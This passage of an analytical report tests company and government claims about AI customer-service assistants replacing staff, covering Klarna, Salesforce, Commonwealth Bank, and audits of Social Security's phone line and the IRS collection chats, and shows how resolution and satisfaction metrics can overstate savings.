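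The improvement may not extend to every centre either. *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a field study by Zhang and Narayandas at a meal-delivery company, found that an AI tool improved the mood of agents who worked only on chat. It worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels, where they had no such help and the work seemed worse by comparison.

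## What happened at firms that tied service job cuts to AI?

The field studies of assistants and agent-assist tools measured human agents' time but not jobs. Several large firms have announced how many people an assistant replaced without explaining how they calculated the number. Outsiders can partly check these claims because the firms also publish figures on contacts, costs and staff, which should be consistent with one another.

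Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, made the most famous claim. It is also the easiest to test, because Klarna has updated its figure several times and had to disclose its accounts when it listed on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2025.

### The work of 700 people

In February 2024, Klarna announced the results of its AI assistant's first month. OpenAI, which supplies the model, lists them in its customer story *Klarna*. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers resolved their errands in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

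Both companies had a stake in these figures. OpenAI was selling its models, and Klarna was reportedly talking to banks about a stock-market listing (Hogg, 2024, *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*). Neither company explained its method. Klarna gave no time window for the 25% fall in repeat inquiries, and it can't have followed any customer for much longer than a month. It is also unclear whether Klarna counted customers who phoned after a failed chat.

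The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024) describes a test from the same week. The author bought something through Klarna and questioned the assistant about it for 15 minutes. It always answered within 20 seconds, included details of the purchase, and said nothing false. But it mostly found and repeated passages from Klarna's documentation, and it passed anything more complex to a human agent. The author concluded that it was replacing first-line staff who answer the same few questions all day.

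### Do Klarna's figures fit together?

Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, wrote at the time that the company had averaged about 3,000 full-time human customer-service agents. So the assistant took two-thirds of the chats but, by Klarna's estimate, did the work of only 23% of the human agents. A gap like this is normal. Some of the 3,000 presumably answered phone calls or e-mails, and the assistant had taken the easiest chats and passed some of those to human agents.

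The 11-minute figure is harder to reconcile with the figure of 700 people. If human agents had spent 11 minutes on each of the 2.3 million conversations, they would have worked about 422,000 hours a month. A full-time employee is paid for roughly 160 hours a month and may spend 120 of them with customers, after breaks, training and quiet spells. The assistant would then have replaced 2,600 to 3,500 people, most or all of Klarna's human agents.

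The handling time implied by each of Klarna's claims can be calculated from the number of people whose work the assistant is said to do. The 2025 claim comes from an interview summarised in OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, in which Siemiatkowski said the assistant handled 1.3 million errands a month, previously the work of about 800 people.

| Claim | Volume per month | Equivalent staff | Volume per person per month | Implied minutes each |
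|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 2.3 million conversations | 700 | 3,286 | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| 2025 | 1.3 million errands | 800 | 1,625 | 4.4 to 5.9 |

(The lower number of minutes assumes 120 hours a month with customers, and the higher one 160 hours.)

Five or six minutes is a believable handling time for a simple payment question. Two or three minutes is short, even for a person who answers several chats at once.

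Part of the explanation is that human agents usually have two or three chats open at once, so they may spend only four or five minutes on an 11-minute chat. That would lower the estimate to between 900 and 1,800 people, which is still more than 700.

Klarna may also have excluded many conversations when it calculated the 700-agent figure. Some customers will have given up, some will have gone on to a human agent, and others will have asked things they would never have contacted a person about. If each human agent handled 1,625 errands a month, as in the 2025 claim, 700 agents would have handled about 1.1 million, or about half of the conversations in the first month.

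Klarna's change of unit from "conversations" to "errands" supports the same conclusion. One errand can take several conversations, as on Taobao, where an original problem produced about 1.75 contacts. The ratio between Klarna's two volumes is similar, at 1.8, but they are more than a year apart and the match could be a coincidence.

The Pragmatic Engineer suggests another reading, that the assistant did the work of 700 people at any given moment. Klarna would then have needed three shifts, or 2,100 people, to cover the day. That total fits the two-thirds share of chats. It also makes the promised $40 million equal to about $19,000 a year per person, a believable cost for outsourced work, compared with $57,000 for 700 people.

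Klarna's 700 is probably an estimate of full-time jobs, and a fairly modest one given the number of chats. Klarna wrote "full-time agents", and Siemiatkowski later described the 800 as the number of people who did the work "on a monthly basis". The cost argument against this reading is also weaker than it looks. At $19,000 each, 3,000 human agents would have cost $57 million a year, whereas Klarna spent $240 million on customer service and operations in 2023. That budget covers more than human agents' pay, but it is large enough that each agent could have cost much more than $19,000.

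Klarna's agent-equivalent figure is an estimate of work, not a count of people who left, and it rises as the business grows. By November 2025, Klarna had raised the figure from 700 to 853 and put the saving at about $60 million, according to CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025). That is a 22% increase since February 2024, while Klarna's active customers grew by 28% in 2025 alone. Some of the extra 153 "agents" are probably people Klarna would otherwise have hired to serve its new customers.

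### Whose jobs were they?

Most of the people whose work the assistant took over worked for outsourcers, which employed Klarna's 3,000 human agents, according to Siemiatkowski. He expected those affected to move to the outsourcers' other clients in the short term, since the outsourcers together had 200,000 employees. Nobody seems to have published what happened to the affected agents.

Klarna still outsources its customer service. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists outsourced service workers as part of the company's supply chain and excludes them from its headcount. The report describes annual visits to their workplaces and anonymous surveys of them, but does not give the number of workers. Without that number, an outsider can't check whether 700 or 853 jobs disappeared.

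News reports often mention the assistant alongside the decline in Klarna's own workforce, from about 5,000 to 3,800 people and then to 3,149 by the end of 2025. But the people whose work the assistant does are mainly not Klarna employees. Klarna credits AI for the 49% fall in its headcount since late 2022, but the assistant did not launch until early 2024. A spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain the fall in 2023. By then, Klarna was recruiting only engineers.

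Most of the recent decline came from Klarna not replacing employees who left. In 2025, 740 employees left, and the year's totals suggest that the company replaced fewer than one in four of them. Siemiatkowski wants a still smaller workforce. He spoke of 2,000 employees in an interview cited by Fortune (2024), and he now expects to have fewer than that by 2030.

*Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises an interview from early 2026 in which he said that nobody at Klarna had lost a job, and that the company had instead sent less work to outsourcers and left vacancies unfilled. This may well be true, but it is little evidence of what happened to customer service jobs overall, because the reduction fell on the outsourcers.

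### What customer service cost Klarna

Klarna's accounts are a second way to test the claim. If the assistant saved a lot of human work, customer service costs should have fallen or grown more slowly than the business. The accounts combine these costs with "operations" in one line.

| Period | Customer service and operations | Change on a year earlier | Growth of the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | – | – |
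| 2023 | $240 million | −16% | – |
| 2024 | $203 million | −15% | – |
| Last quarter of 2025 | $51 million | +10% | Purchases +32%, active customers +28% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | +14% | Purchases +18%, active customers +8% |

The newsletter Fintech Takes noticed in Klarna's listing prospectus that yearly costs fell by $47 million in the year before the assistant launched and by $37 million in 2024. The 2024 fall is close to the promised $40 million, but costs were already dropping that fast, so the assistant may have continued an existing trend rather than started a new one.

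Klarna often quotes its customer service cost per transaction, which CX Dive (2025) reports fell by 40%, from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025. The first of those two years was before the assistant launched. Cost per transaction also falls when existing customers make more small purchases, even if they contact the company as often as before.

Figures from the end of 2025 are better evidence that Klarna was saving work. According to Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), the 10% rise in costs was only 2% without exchange-rate changes. Purchases grew by 23% on the same basis, so Klarna served a much larger business for almost the same money. The assistant is a likely reason, but the accounts don't show how much was due to it rather than to cheaper outsourcing, a better app or customers having fewer problems.

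The pattern was weaker by mid-2026. Klarna (2026) reported that customer service and operations cost 14% more in the second quarter than a year earlier, while active customers rose by 8%. The cost per active customer therefore rose by about 5%, though exchange rates may again explain part of this. Klarna's card had also grown from 1.3 million to 6.5 million active users, and people who pay by card every day probably have more questions than people who occasionally pay in instalments. Klarna may also have been spending more on human agents, as its chief executive had promised.

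### Lower quality and new human agents

Siemiatkowski admitted in 2025 that Klarna had focused too much on cost. "What you end up having is lower quality", he told Bloomberg, as quoted by Finextra, and he promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna began testing a small group of remote human agents who could choose when to work. In September, he told Reuters that Klarna "probably over indexed" on cutting costs and had spent six months correcting this.

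Klarna kept using its assistant, although many news reports described the decision to add human agents as the assistant's failure. In the interview summarised by OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski said Klarna was giving the assistant more work, and that the new human agents would take complex conversations that outsourcers had handled. His complaint about quality seems to have been at least partly about cheap human support. Klarna had reported steady customer satisfaction throughout, which makes more sense if the problem mainly affected the minority of customers with difficult cases.

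The hiring also appears small from the public figures. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) mentions just over two dozen open positions on Klarna's jobs page across the whole company, though flexible human agents may not be listed there. By February 2026, Klarna was recruiting its most enthusiastic customers to work part-time from home. Siemiatkowski said their satisfaction scores were "through the roof", but Mitchell gives neither the scores nor the number of recruits.

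The customers Klarna recruits make its staffing even harder to measure. If a hundred of them each work five hours a week, they do the work of about 13 full-time agents, and Klarna may not count any of them as employees. A firm that moves complex contacts from outsourcers to part-time workers could report a smaller outsourced workforce and an unchanged headcount, even though people still do that work.

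The Pragmatic Engineer argues that Klarna could have automated its simplest contacts years earlier without a language model. In the article, a software engineer recalls that Citibank automated 95% of its phone-support requests over two years from around 2008 and closed a call centre in Mexico with 7,000 employees. The bank let its most valuable customers skip the automated system because it irritated them. The Citibank account is one person's recollection. If the article is right about Klarna, firms that already have a scripted bot handling simple contacts should expect to save less than Klarna did, as in the T-Tech tests.

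### Salesforce's support staff

In 2025, Salesforce made a larger claim, about its own employees. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, told a podcast that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". Over the previous nine months, Salesforce's assistant had handled about 1.5 million customer conversations and human agents about the same number, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports the interview and the reaction to it.

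Salesforce also sells the assistant as Agentforce, and more than 12,500 companies were building on it at the time. When financial analysts pressed Benioff about the cuts, he said it was hard for people "to get their head around what's possible" and then described how much other companies could save. An unnamed former employee wrote in a widely shared post that the product wasn't ready. Neither was a neutral source, and neither published data that could settle the question.

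The assistant and the human staff handled equal numbers of conversations, but the assistant's half probably contained far less than half of the work, because conversations at Salesforce differ enormously in length. Five thousand people who handle 1.5 million conversations in nine months average 300 each, or fewer than two per working day. Many of them are engineers who diagnose technical faults, and an assistant that tells a customer which menu to open doesn't replace half a day of an engineer's time.

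Salesforce's subsidiary Tableau reported that support cases on Salesforce's help site fell by 5%. If that period is typical, the AI assistant can explain only a small part of the 44% cut in staff. Salesforce may also have saved time on the remaining cases with agent-assist tools, accepted slower service, or been overstaffed to begin with. Benioff did not break down the 4,000 job cuts by cause.

Salesforce's account of where the support staff went is also incomplete. The company later wrote that it had moved "hundreds" of support engineers to growing parts of the business and left other vacancies unfilled. At the average turnover in MaxContact's UK survey, a nine-month hiring freeze would have reduced 9,000 people to about 6,800. Subtracting several hundred transfers still leaves well over 5,000. Either the reduction began before the assistant arrived, or staff left in other ways that Salesforce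 didn't describe.

Salesforce also made some of the reduction by moving support staff into other jobs. One former support engineer now handles contract renewals and also answers customers' technical questions. Others help customers set up products or check that they are using them properly. Salesforce hopes this will prevent support cases, and it may, but these people still help customers. Counting only the support department therefore overstates the drop in human work.

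The resolution rate that Salesforce quoted for the assistant on its help site fell from 84% in early 2025 to 63% by the time the assistant had handled 2.6 million conversations. Salesforce may have given it harder questions, so the assistant didn't necessarily get worse. But the rate counts every conversation without a handoff as resolved, so a manager who planned staffing on the 84% would have expected human agents to receive 16 of every 100 conversations, when they would have received 37.

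Benioff acknowledged to investors that there was "a lot that cannot be resolved" by the assistant and that people had to take over, according to HR Dive. Critics predicted that Salesforce would end up like Klarna, which had reportedly asked marketing, engineering and legal employees to answer phones. Salesforce's later account gives no sign of large-scale rehiring, though the company would have little reason to publicize it.

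ServiceNow, which competes with Salesforce in selling AI for customer support, reportedly kept its support headcount steady while its own AI deflected 75% of queries. Salesforce's AI had a lower rate, yet the company cut its support staff by almost half. The two firms may define their rates differently, but the contrast suggests that a company's decisions about growth and service affect headcount at least as much as its AI's success rate does.

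### Large activity counts and small savings

Benioff also cited two Salesforce clients as examples. One was DirecTV, the US television provider, where AI systems were carrying out 50,000 actions a week and had saved billing staff nearly 300 hours of work in under a year. That is about a sixth of one full-time employee's annual hours. Even if the systems had run at that rate for only ten weeks, the saving would be about two seconds per action. The 300 hours cover only billing inquiries, so the total saving may be larger.

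Reddit cut its average resolution time from 8.9 minutes to 1.4. Like Klarna's fall from 11 minutes to 2, this measures how long it takes to settle an issue, not how long human agents work. The average would fall if the assistant took over most of the contacts human agents used to handle, but also if it attracted many new quick questions while human agents kept all their old ones. Reddit would have to publish how many contacts still reach a person, and how long those take to handle, before anyone could estimate the effect on jobs.

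### Commonwealth Bank's 45 roles

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service roles after introducing an AI "voice bot" for phone calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but a union challenged its figures.

The decision to cut 45 roles looks doubtful given the number of calls involved. At eight minutes each, 2,000 calls a week take about 267 hours. That is the work of seven people if they spend their whole 38-hour week on calls, or about 12 if breaks, training and waiting between calls leave them 60% of the week for calls. The calls would have to last about half an hour each to justify cutting 45 roles, and bots normally take the short ones. The bank may have had other reasons to think it was overstaffed, but it didn't present them.

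The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's employees, disputed that calls had fallen. The union's *WIN* reports that call volumes were rising, managers were offering overtime, and team leaders were answering calls. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank refused to share its call data.

The bank reversed the decision in August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees and let them keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. The bank did not mention call volumes in its statement, but the union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months.

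The bank had an interest in presenting the episode as a planning mistake, and the union had an interest in showing that companies use AI as a cover for job cuts. The overtime supports the union's claim that the bank was short of staff, because a centre with 45 people to spare doesn't normally pay for extra hours.

But the reversal doesn't prove that the bot failed, because it may have removed 2,000 calls a week while other calls increased by more. The bank had about 2,400 contact-centre staff. If all of them spent 60% of their time on eight-minute calls, they would answer about 410,000 calls a week, and an increase of half a per cent would offset the calls the bot removed. If only a quarter of them answered calls, an increase of 2% would be enough. Ordinary events, such as a new scam or a change in interest rates, can easily increase calls by that much.

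The bank had therefore mistaken a small reduction in one part of its workload for a reduction in the total. It could have avoided the mistake by waiting a few months or testing the bot against a comparison group. Either would have been a small burden compared with the apology and the tribunal case.

Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, announced more than 500 job cuts at around the same time and said its growing use of AI was not the reason. A company has an incentive to deny AI's role when a union is watching, just as Klarna and Salesforce had an incentive to credit AI when talking to investors and buyers. A firm's explanation of a job cut is therefore weak evidence, whether it credits AI or denies its role, unless the firm also publishes how many contacts reach people and how long those contacts take.

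## What have government auditors found about automated phone and chat lines?

Outsiders rarely see a company's contact records. Commonwealth Bank's union went to a tribunal partly because the bank wouldn't share its call data. Large US government agencies have an inspector general, whose office can examine the agency's logs and publish what it finds. Two of these offices recently examined automated customer service. One audited the main phone line of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits. The other audited the chats that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers to people who owe tax or haven't filed a return.

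### Social Security's phone assistant

The Social Security Administration's (SSA) national 800 number received about 94 million calls between October 2024 and September 2025. In April 2025, SSA added an AI assistant that greets callers, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* by AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. Callers can try to get past it by saying "agent".

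It is unclear how much the assistant relies on a language model. AARP describes it as generative AI, but the inspector general's staff describe a conversational chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions, and callers have reported canned replies. In *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, from KFF Health News, a former SSA technology chief said her team had worked on such a bot but wanted to clean up the policy data behind it before launching. The software probably interprets what the caller says and picks a prepared answer. That would make it much less capable than Keeta's assistant, which can look up an order and issue a refund. SSA also has an automated menu that can confirm benefits, order a replacement Medicare card and check a claim's status, and its figures combine the menu with the assistant.

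AARP made about 25 test calls in 2025, and on some of them SSA's phone assistant couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. When a tester asked how to estimate a benefit, it recommended the website. Asked again, it explained how to apply online. A lawyer at a Philadelphia legal-aid group described a client who asked about an overpayment and was told about a railroad pension scheme. The assistant hung up on other clients once it treated their question as answered. The lawyer also said that it had improved dramatically since its launch, and SSA has had more than a year since then to improve it further.

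SSA would probably count many of these callers as successes. It treats a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller neither gave a response nor completed a task before hanging up. This rule resembles the "assumed resolution" that software vendors bill for. Even under this generous rule, 3.8 million callers abandoned the automated system between May and September 2025, and it served about 10 million. More than a quarter of the callers whose calls ended in the automated system therefore hung up without responding or completing a task.

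### A seven-minute answer and a 46-minute wait

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the phone audit after SSA removed several waiting times from its website. The SSA Office of the Inspector General published the results in December 2025 as *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The auditors recalculated SSA's monthly figures from the phone system's data and found them accurate. SSA's main measure, the average speed of answer, fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes in September.

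But the measure leaves out most of the waiting. When SSA expects a wait of more than five minutes, it offers to call back, and it records a wait of zero minutes for callers who accept the first offer. Of the 33 million callers who reached an employee that year, 23.8 million did so through a callback and 9.3 million stayed on hold.

| Month | Published average speed of answer | Wait for callers who stayed on hold | Wait for a callback | Average wait for both groups (calculated) |
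|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 minutes | 51 minutes | 109 minutes | 95 minutes |
| January 2025 | 30 minutes | 100 minutes | 152 minutes | 137 minutes |
| September 2025 | 7 minutes | 19 minutes | 62 minutes | 46 minutes |

The last column is calculated from the other three. The published average counts callbacks as zero minutes, so dividing it by the wait on hold gives the share of callers who stayed on hold, about 37% in September. The other 63% waited 62 minutes for a callback, so the average for everyone was about 46 minutes.

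The auditors had apparently planned to publish this number themselves. According to the Washington Post, as quoted by Common Dreams, a draft put the "total wait time" in 2025 at between 46 minutes and over two hours, and the figure disappeared after SSA reviewed the draft. The deletion is a reason to be cautious about the audit's favourable summary, but the detailed figures remained, and the calculated waits match the draft's range.

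SSA has some reason to count callbacks separately, since waiting an hour for a call is less tiresome than spending an hour on hold. But the seven-minute figure counts callback waits as zero, and the agency's press release on the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), called it "the average wait time".

The averages also exclude about 25 million calls that ended without any service. Some callers hung up or heard a message to try again later, and others missed their callback. SSA also cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day, so those people have to start again. Some of the 94 million calls were therefore repeat calls that SSA caused by not serving people the first time.

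Waits have fallen further since the audit. SSA reported an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the year to September 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). In August, the Social Security Administration (2026) had announced a 98% reduction, from 34 minutes in the 2024 financial year to 0.6 minutes in July 2026. The 34-minute figure covers only the first seven months of that year, and the full-year average was 28 minutes. The 0.6-minute average could mean that almost nobody waits, or that most callers who would have waited accepted a callback. SSA no longer publishes callback times, so outsiders can't tell which. The inspector general's list of 2026 audits, which runs to mid-July, includes no follow-up on the phone line.

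### Why the queue got shorter

The assistant was one of several changes in 2025. The auditors credited a new phone system and the transfer of staff, and in their monthly figures, wait times closely followed staffing and call volume.

| Month in 2025 | Callers served by staff or software | Average speed of answer | Employees available for the 800 number |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 7.7 million | 19.7 minutes | 4,361 |
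| May | 5.1 million | 11.6 minutes | 4,099 |
| June | 4.9 million | 13.3 minutes | 4,052 |
| July | 5.3 million | 7.5 minutes | 5,032 |
| September | 5.1 million | 7.0 minutes | 4,899 |

Between March and May, calls were answered faster even though the phone staff shrank by 6%. The assistant was introduced during those months, but a surge in calls also ended. Many people had phoned early in the year about a new law that changed the benefits of over 3 million people. The audit has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

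The cause of the July improvement is clearer. SSA began assigning about 1,000 field office employees to the phones each day, which increased the available staff by roughly a quarter. The average speed of answer fell by 44% from June to July, although the line served more callers. The assistant was running in both months.

Automation's share of calls doesn't follow the waits closely either. KFF Health News cites SSA as putting it at nearly 41% in July, whereas in September automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls, or 31%. Yet September's answers were slightly faster. (The 5.1 million covers only callers whom staff or software served, so automation's share of all incoming calls was lower.)

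The audit also reports that automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 financial year, compared with about 300,000 the year before. The AI assistant can't account for most of that increase, because it started only in April and SSA counted 24.7 million of the year's 34.7 million automated calls before May. Until May, SSA also counted each automated response as a separate call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office address counted twice. After SSA corrected this, the count was about 2 million calls a month.

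The agency's announcements sometimes use even looser measures. In July 2025, *Social Security Achieves Key Milestones in Customer Service Transformation* (2025) reported that 90% of calls were served by "automated self-service options or convenient callbacks." A callback takes a human agent as long as any other call, so the 90% figure is a poor measure of how much work the software saved.

### Did Social Security's staff answer fewer calls?

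A table that the Social Security Administration sent to Congress in 2026 is more useful for the staffing question than the waiting times. It compares October to April in three successive years and covers both the 800 number and the field offices' own phone lines, so the two can be added together to show how the total changed.

| October to April | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 81.7 million | 102.5 million | 80.4 million |
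| Calls that employees answered | 31.0 million | 32.8 million | 34.7 million |
| – on the 800 number | 16.3 million | 17.5 million | 22.9 million |
| – in field offices | 14.7 million | 15.3 million | 11.8 million |
| Calls that automation handled | 6.7 million | 26.1 million (too high, because of the counting error) | 18.9 million |
| Visits to field offices | 18.6 million | 17.7 million | 16.9 million |

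Automation handled nearly three times as many calls in 2025–26 as two years earlier, and employees answered 12% more. The number of incoming calls hardly changed, but the number that went unserved fell from about 44 million to 27 million.

The likely explanation is that the line had been overloaded. When far more people call than the staff can answer, software that takes some callers out of the queue shortens the wait for the others and lets more of them through, but the human agents stay just as busy. Automation can reduce the number of people the line needs only after the queue clears. The assistant may still have saved SSA from hiring, since without it some of those 18.9 million callers would presumably have asked for a person.

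SSA achieved much of the increase in calls answered on the 800 number by adding staff. The notes to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank critical of the cuts, cite reports that SSA moved another 500 field-office employees to the phones in December 2025 and 800 claims processors in January 2026, with more staff following in February. The line answered 31% more calls than in the same months a year earlier. It had about 27% more staff on average, assuming everyone moved by January stayed on the phones full-time and the original phone staff held steady.

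SSA first described the transfers as "temporarily assigning a small percentage" of field-office staff, in a statement quoted by WBHM's *Efforts to shrink Social Security's phone wait times*. On 4 December 2026, Federal News Network's *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* reported permanent moves intended to improve services and workloads in the phone centre. SSA was still looking for people to support its phone service twenty months after launching its assistant.

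SSA's workforce shrank during the same period, from about 57,400 in January 2025 to 49,900 a year later, but the cuts don't show that the assistant replaced anyone. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* notes that SSA's leadership set a goal in March 2025 of losing 7,000 employees. The assistant launched the following month.

CBPP argues that moving staff to the phones delays work elsewhere. A caller may get through sooner but learn that a claim is stuck because the person who would have processed it is now answering calls. This is plausible, and such a caller would probably phone again. But SSA's own table doesn't show backlogs growing overall. Items waiting in the processing centres fell from 6.2 million in April 2025 to 4.9 million in April 2026, and pending initial disability claims also fell. The auditors didn't examine field-office workloads.

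Field-office visits fell by 9% over the two years, so they give no clear sign of failed phone calls either. But SSA was moving visitors to appointments, which rose from 1 million to 5.6 million, and the visitor count leaves out people who couldn't get one. CBPP also cites leaked documents in which the agency planned to halve field-office visits in 2026.

The audit contains no count of repeat calls. The nearest measure is a survey in which 87% of respondents said that SSA had resolved their issue on the first contact. SSA offers the survey only to callers who spoke to an employee, which excludes anyone who got a wrong answer from the assistant and hung up. A staff union says managers cause repeat calls by telling employees to finish calls within five or six minutes, according to an article posted by Rep. Larson's office. Nobody has published data to test this claim, but SSA could do so by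 matching callers' phone numbers or Social Security numbers across a month.

### The tax agency's collection chats

The IRS service is older and simpler. It belongs to the Automated Collection System, the part of the agency that pursues unpaid tax and missing returns. A taxpayer starts with a chatbot on one of four IRS web pages and can then ask for a live chat with an employee. The chatbot dates from December 2021 and gives preprogrammed replies. IRS officials told the auditors that it uses no generative AI and that the agency's AI strategy was on hold indefinitely. Because the chatbot is scripted, its failures are poor evidence about newer assistants.

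In an internal document, IRS officials attributed a fall in phone calls to the agency's chatbot, and a 2023 plan credited live chat with saving time for taxpayers and employees. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) checked these claims in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (June 2026). The IRS could not support them because it had no performance measures for the chats and had never studied their effect on its phone lines. It had still made live chat permanent in June 2025.

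The logs were also unreliable. They showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the software allowed only three. IRS technicians think employees sometimes left finished chats open, so the software kept counting them until it closed them automatically after four hours. Only 193 of more than 16,000 records showed an impossible number of chats, but the underlying fault is in how the software calculates handling time. The IRS therefore couldn't estimate how much staff time a chat takes, or whether chats save labour compared with calls. In December 2025, the agency and its supplier were still looking for the cause.

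TIGTA also tried to find out how the chats ended. The logs contained 635,684 outcome codes for 613,056 live chats because employees sometimes recorded several codes or none. Of those codes, 46% indicated a resolved chat.

| Unresolved live chats, 2023 and 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Taxpayer left before reaching an employee | 136,838 |
| Chat disconnected | 127,288 |
| Employee told the taxpayer to phone instead | 81,377 |
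| Total | 345,503 |

The 81,377 referrals, about 13% of all outcomes, are a rare direct count of work that one channel passes to another. An employee spent time on each chat, and if the taxpayer followed the advice to call, a second employee spent time on the call. The true share of people who had to make contact again was probably higher, because some of the disconnected taxpayers will have tried again, and because the IRS also counts a chat as resolved when the employee refers the taxpayer to a different department.

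The IRS doesn't know why employees made these referrals because they had no way to record a reason. Employees may have been unable to discuss an account because they couldn't confirm the taxpayer's identity. Until 2025, a taxpayer who picked the wrong option at the start of the chatbot couldn't fix this later. The IRS then began letting employees send an identity verification link during the chat, but managers worried that an employee might sit idle for 15 to 20 minutes while the taxpayer created an online account. The chatbot now warns people that they need an account first. Connecting the identity check to the chat may prevent more repeat contacts than better-worded answers would.

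In March 2025, TIGTA auditors typed 53 keywords into the IRS chatbot's search box, and it failed to recognise or properly answer 44 of them, including "Debit Card". Some searches returned computer code. The prepared paths worked better. The auditors found weaknesses in 29 of the 206 they tried. The IRS says it has since fixed the broken links and poor replies. TIGTA did not test the collection system's voice bots, which handle payment plans by phone and might save more staff time.

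The number of IRS employees who answer the chats fell by a fifth, from 159 to 127, by July 2025, but this was part of a government-wide reduction. The IRS had also limited them to one chat at a time in April 2025, which lowers the risk of revealing one taxpayer's details to another but means each chat takes up more of an employee's day. The IRS had no reliable measure of what the chatbot contributed.

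### Answered or resolved

In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, recommended that the agency measure the quality of its chatbot and voice bot service and whether the IRS resolved the issue. The IRS replied that it already surveys users about satisfaction, ease of use and whether the bot helped. The Advocate answered that satisfaction surveys can't show why an interaction failed. The recommendation is now closed as "partially adopted".

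The surveys may be weaker than the reply to the Advocate suggests. The collection chatbot asks users two questions and thanks them for feedback that will "help improve our service", but IRS officials told TIGTA that they do not collect or review the answers. The reply may have referred to other IRS bots.

The IRS is also introducing a broader measure, the Customer Response Rate, which it planned to start using by 1 October 2026. It adds the calls and live chats that employees answer to the paper cases they close, then divides the total by everything that came in. The IRS describes the result as the percentage of inquiries resolved. The Advocate objects that the measure must reflect whether the taxpayer's issue was settled. Under the formula as the IRS describes it, a taxpayer who phones three times about one missing refund and reaches an employee each time would count as three resolved inquiries.

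## How do customers respond to the assistants?

Klarna and Salesforce both reported that customers were about as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Firms usually measure this with a short question at the end of a contact, often asking for one to five stars, and average the answers. The averages can match even when customers fare worse with the assistant.

### Who answers the question

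On Taobao, customers rated only 17% of chats. People also complain to companies less than they used to. In Qualtrics' *2026 Consumer Experience Trends Report*, 29% of consumers had told the company about a bad experience, down 7.5 points from 2021, and 30% had told nobody, up nine points.

A low response rate distorts ratings little if the people who answer resemble those who don't, but a survey that appears when a chat ends normally misses customers who have already closed the window. Suppose the 180 customers who gave up on the invented firm's assistant would have given it two stars, and the other 820 would have averaged 4.2. If the firm surveys only the 820, it reports 4.2, while the average for all 1,000 is 3.8. Phone surveys also miss callers who hang up in the queue, so a comparison of chat and phone ratings depends partly on which channel more people abandon.

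Transfers can also distort comparisons between customer ratings of assistants and human agents. A customer whose problem the assistant doesn't solve may rate the contact only once, after reaching a person, and the firm may credit that score to the human agent. Low scores from frustrated customers, like those on Taobao, would then lower the human average and make the assistant look better.

### The same average, but worse on every issue

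Assistants also tend to get the easier contacts. In this invented example, the assistant and the human agents each handle 1,000 rated contacts.

| Type of issue | Assistant: contacts | Assistant: score | Human agents: contacts | Human agents: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 900 | 4.3 | 500 | 4.5 |
| Hard problems | 100 | 3.3 | 500 | 3.9 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.2 | 1,000 | 4.2 |

The assistant scores lower than the staff on both kinds of issue, but the firm could truthfully announce that customers rate it as highly overall. If it handled the same mix of contacts as the human agents, it would average 3.8. The 0.4-point gap in this invented example is about the size of the fall in ratings that Alibaba measured when it randomised standard chats.

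The firm's routing largely determines this mix, since customers aren't good at choosing when to use a chatbot. BizTechReports' *Only 8% of Customers Used a Chatbot* describes a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers were only 2% more likely to use a chatbot for a return or cancellation than for a billing dispute, though chatbots resolved the two at very different rates.

Surveying consumers directly avoids some of these problems. For Qualtrics' *The future of customer service* (2026), 7,001 people in seven countries rated their most recent service contact in December 2025 and January 2026. Contacts handled by AI scored 4.41 for friendliness, compared with 4.36 across all channels, and 4.08 for understanding the issue, compared with 4.16. Qualtrics stresses that AI scored lower on understanding than on friendliness, but its understanding score was only 0.08 points below the average for all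 channels. Solving the problem mattered far more, as overall satisfaction fell to 2.83 when the problem wasn't solved. These are still raw averages, so AI's scores could be higher here too because it handled easier issues.

### One in five saw no benefit

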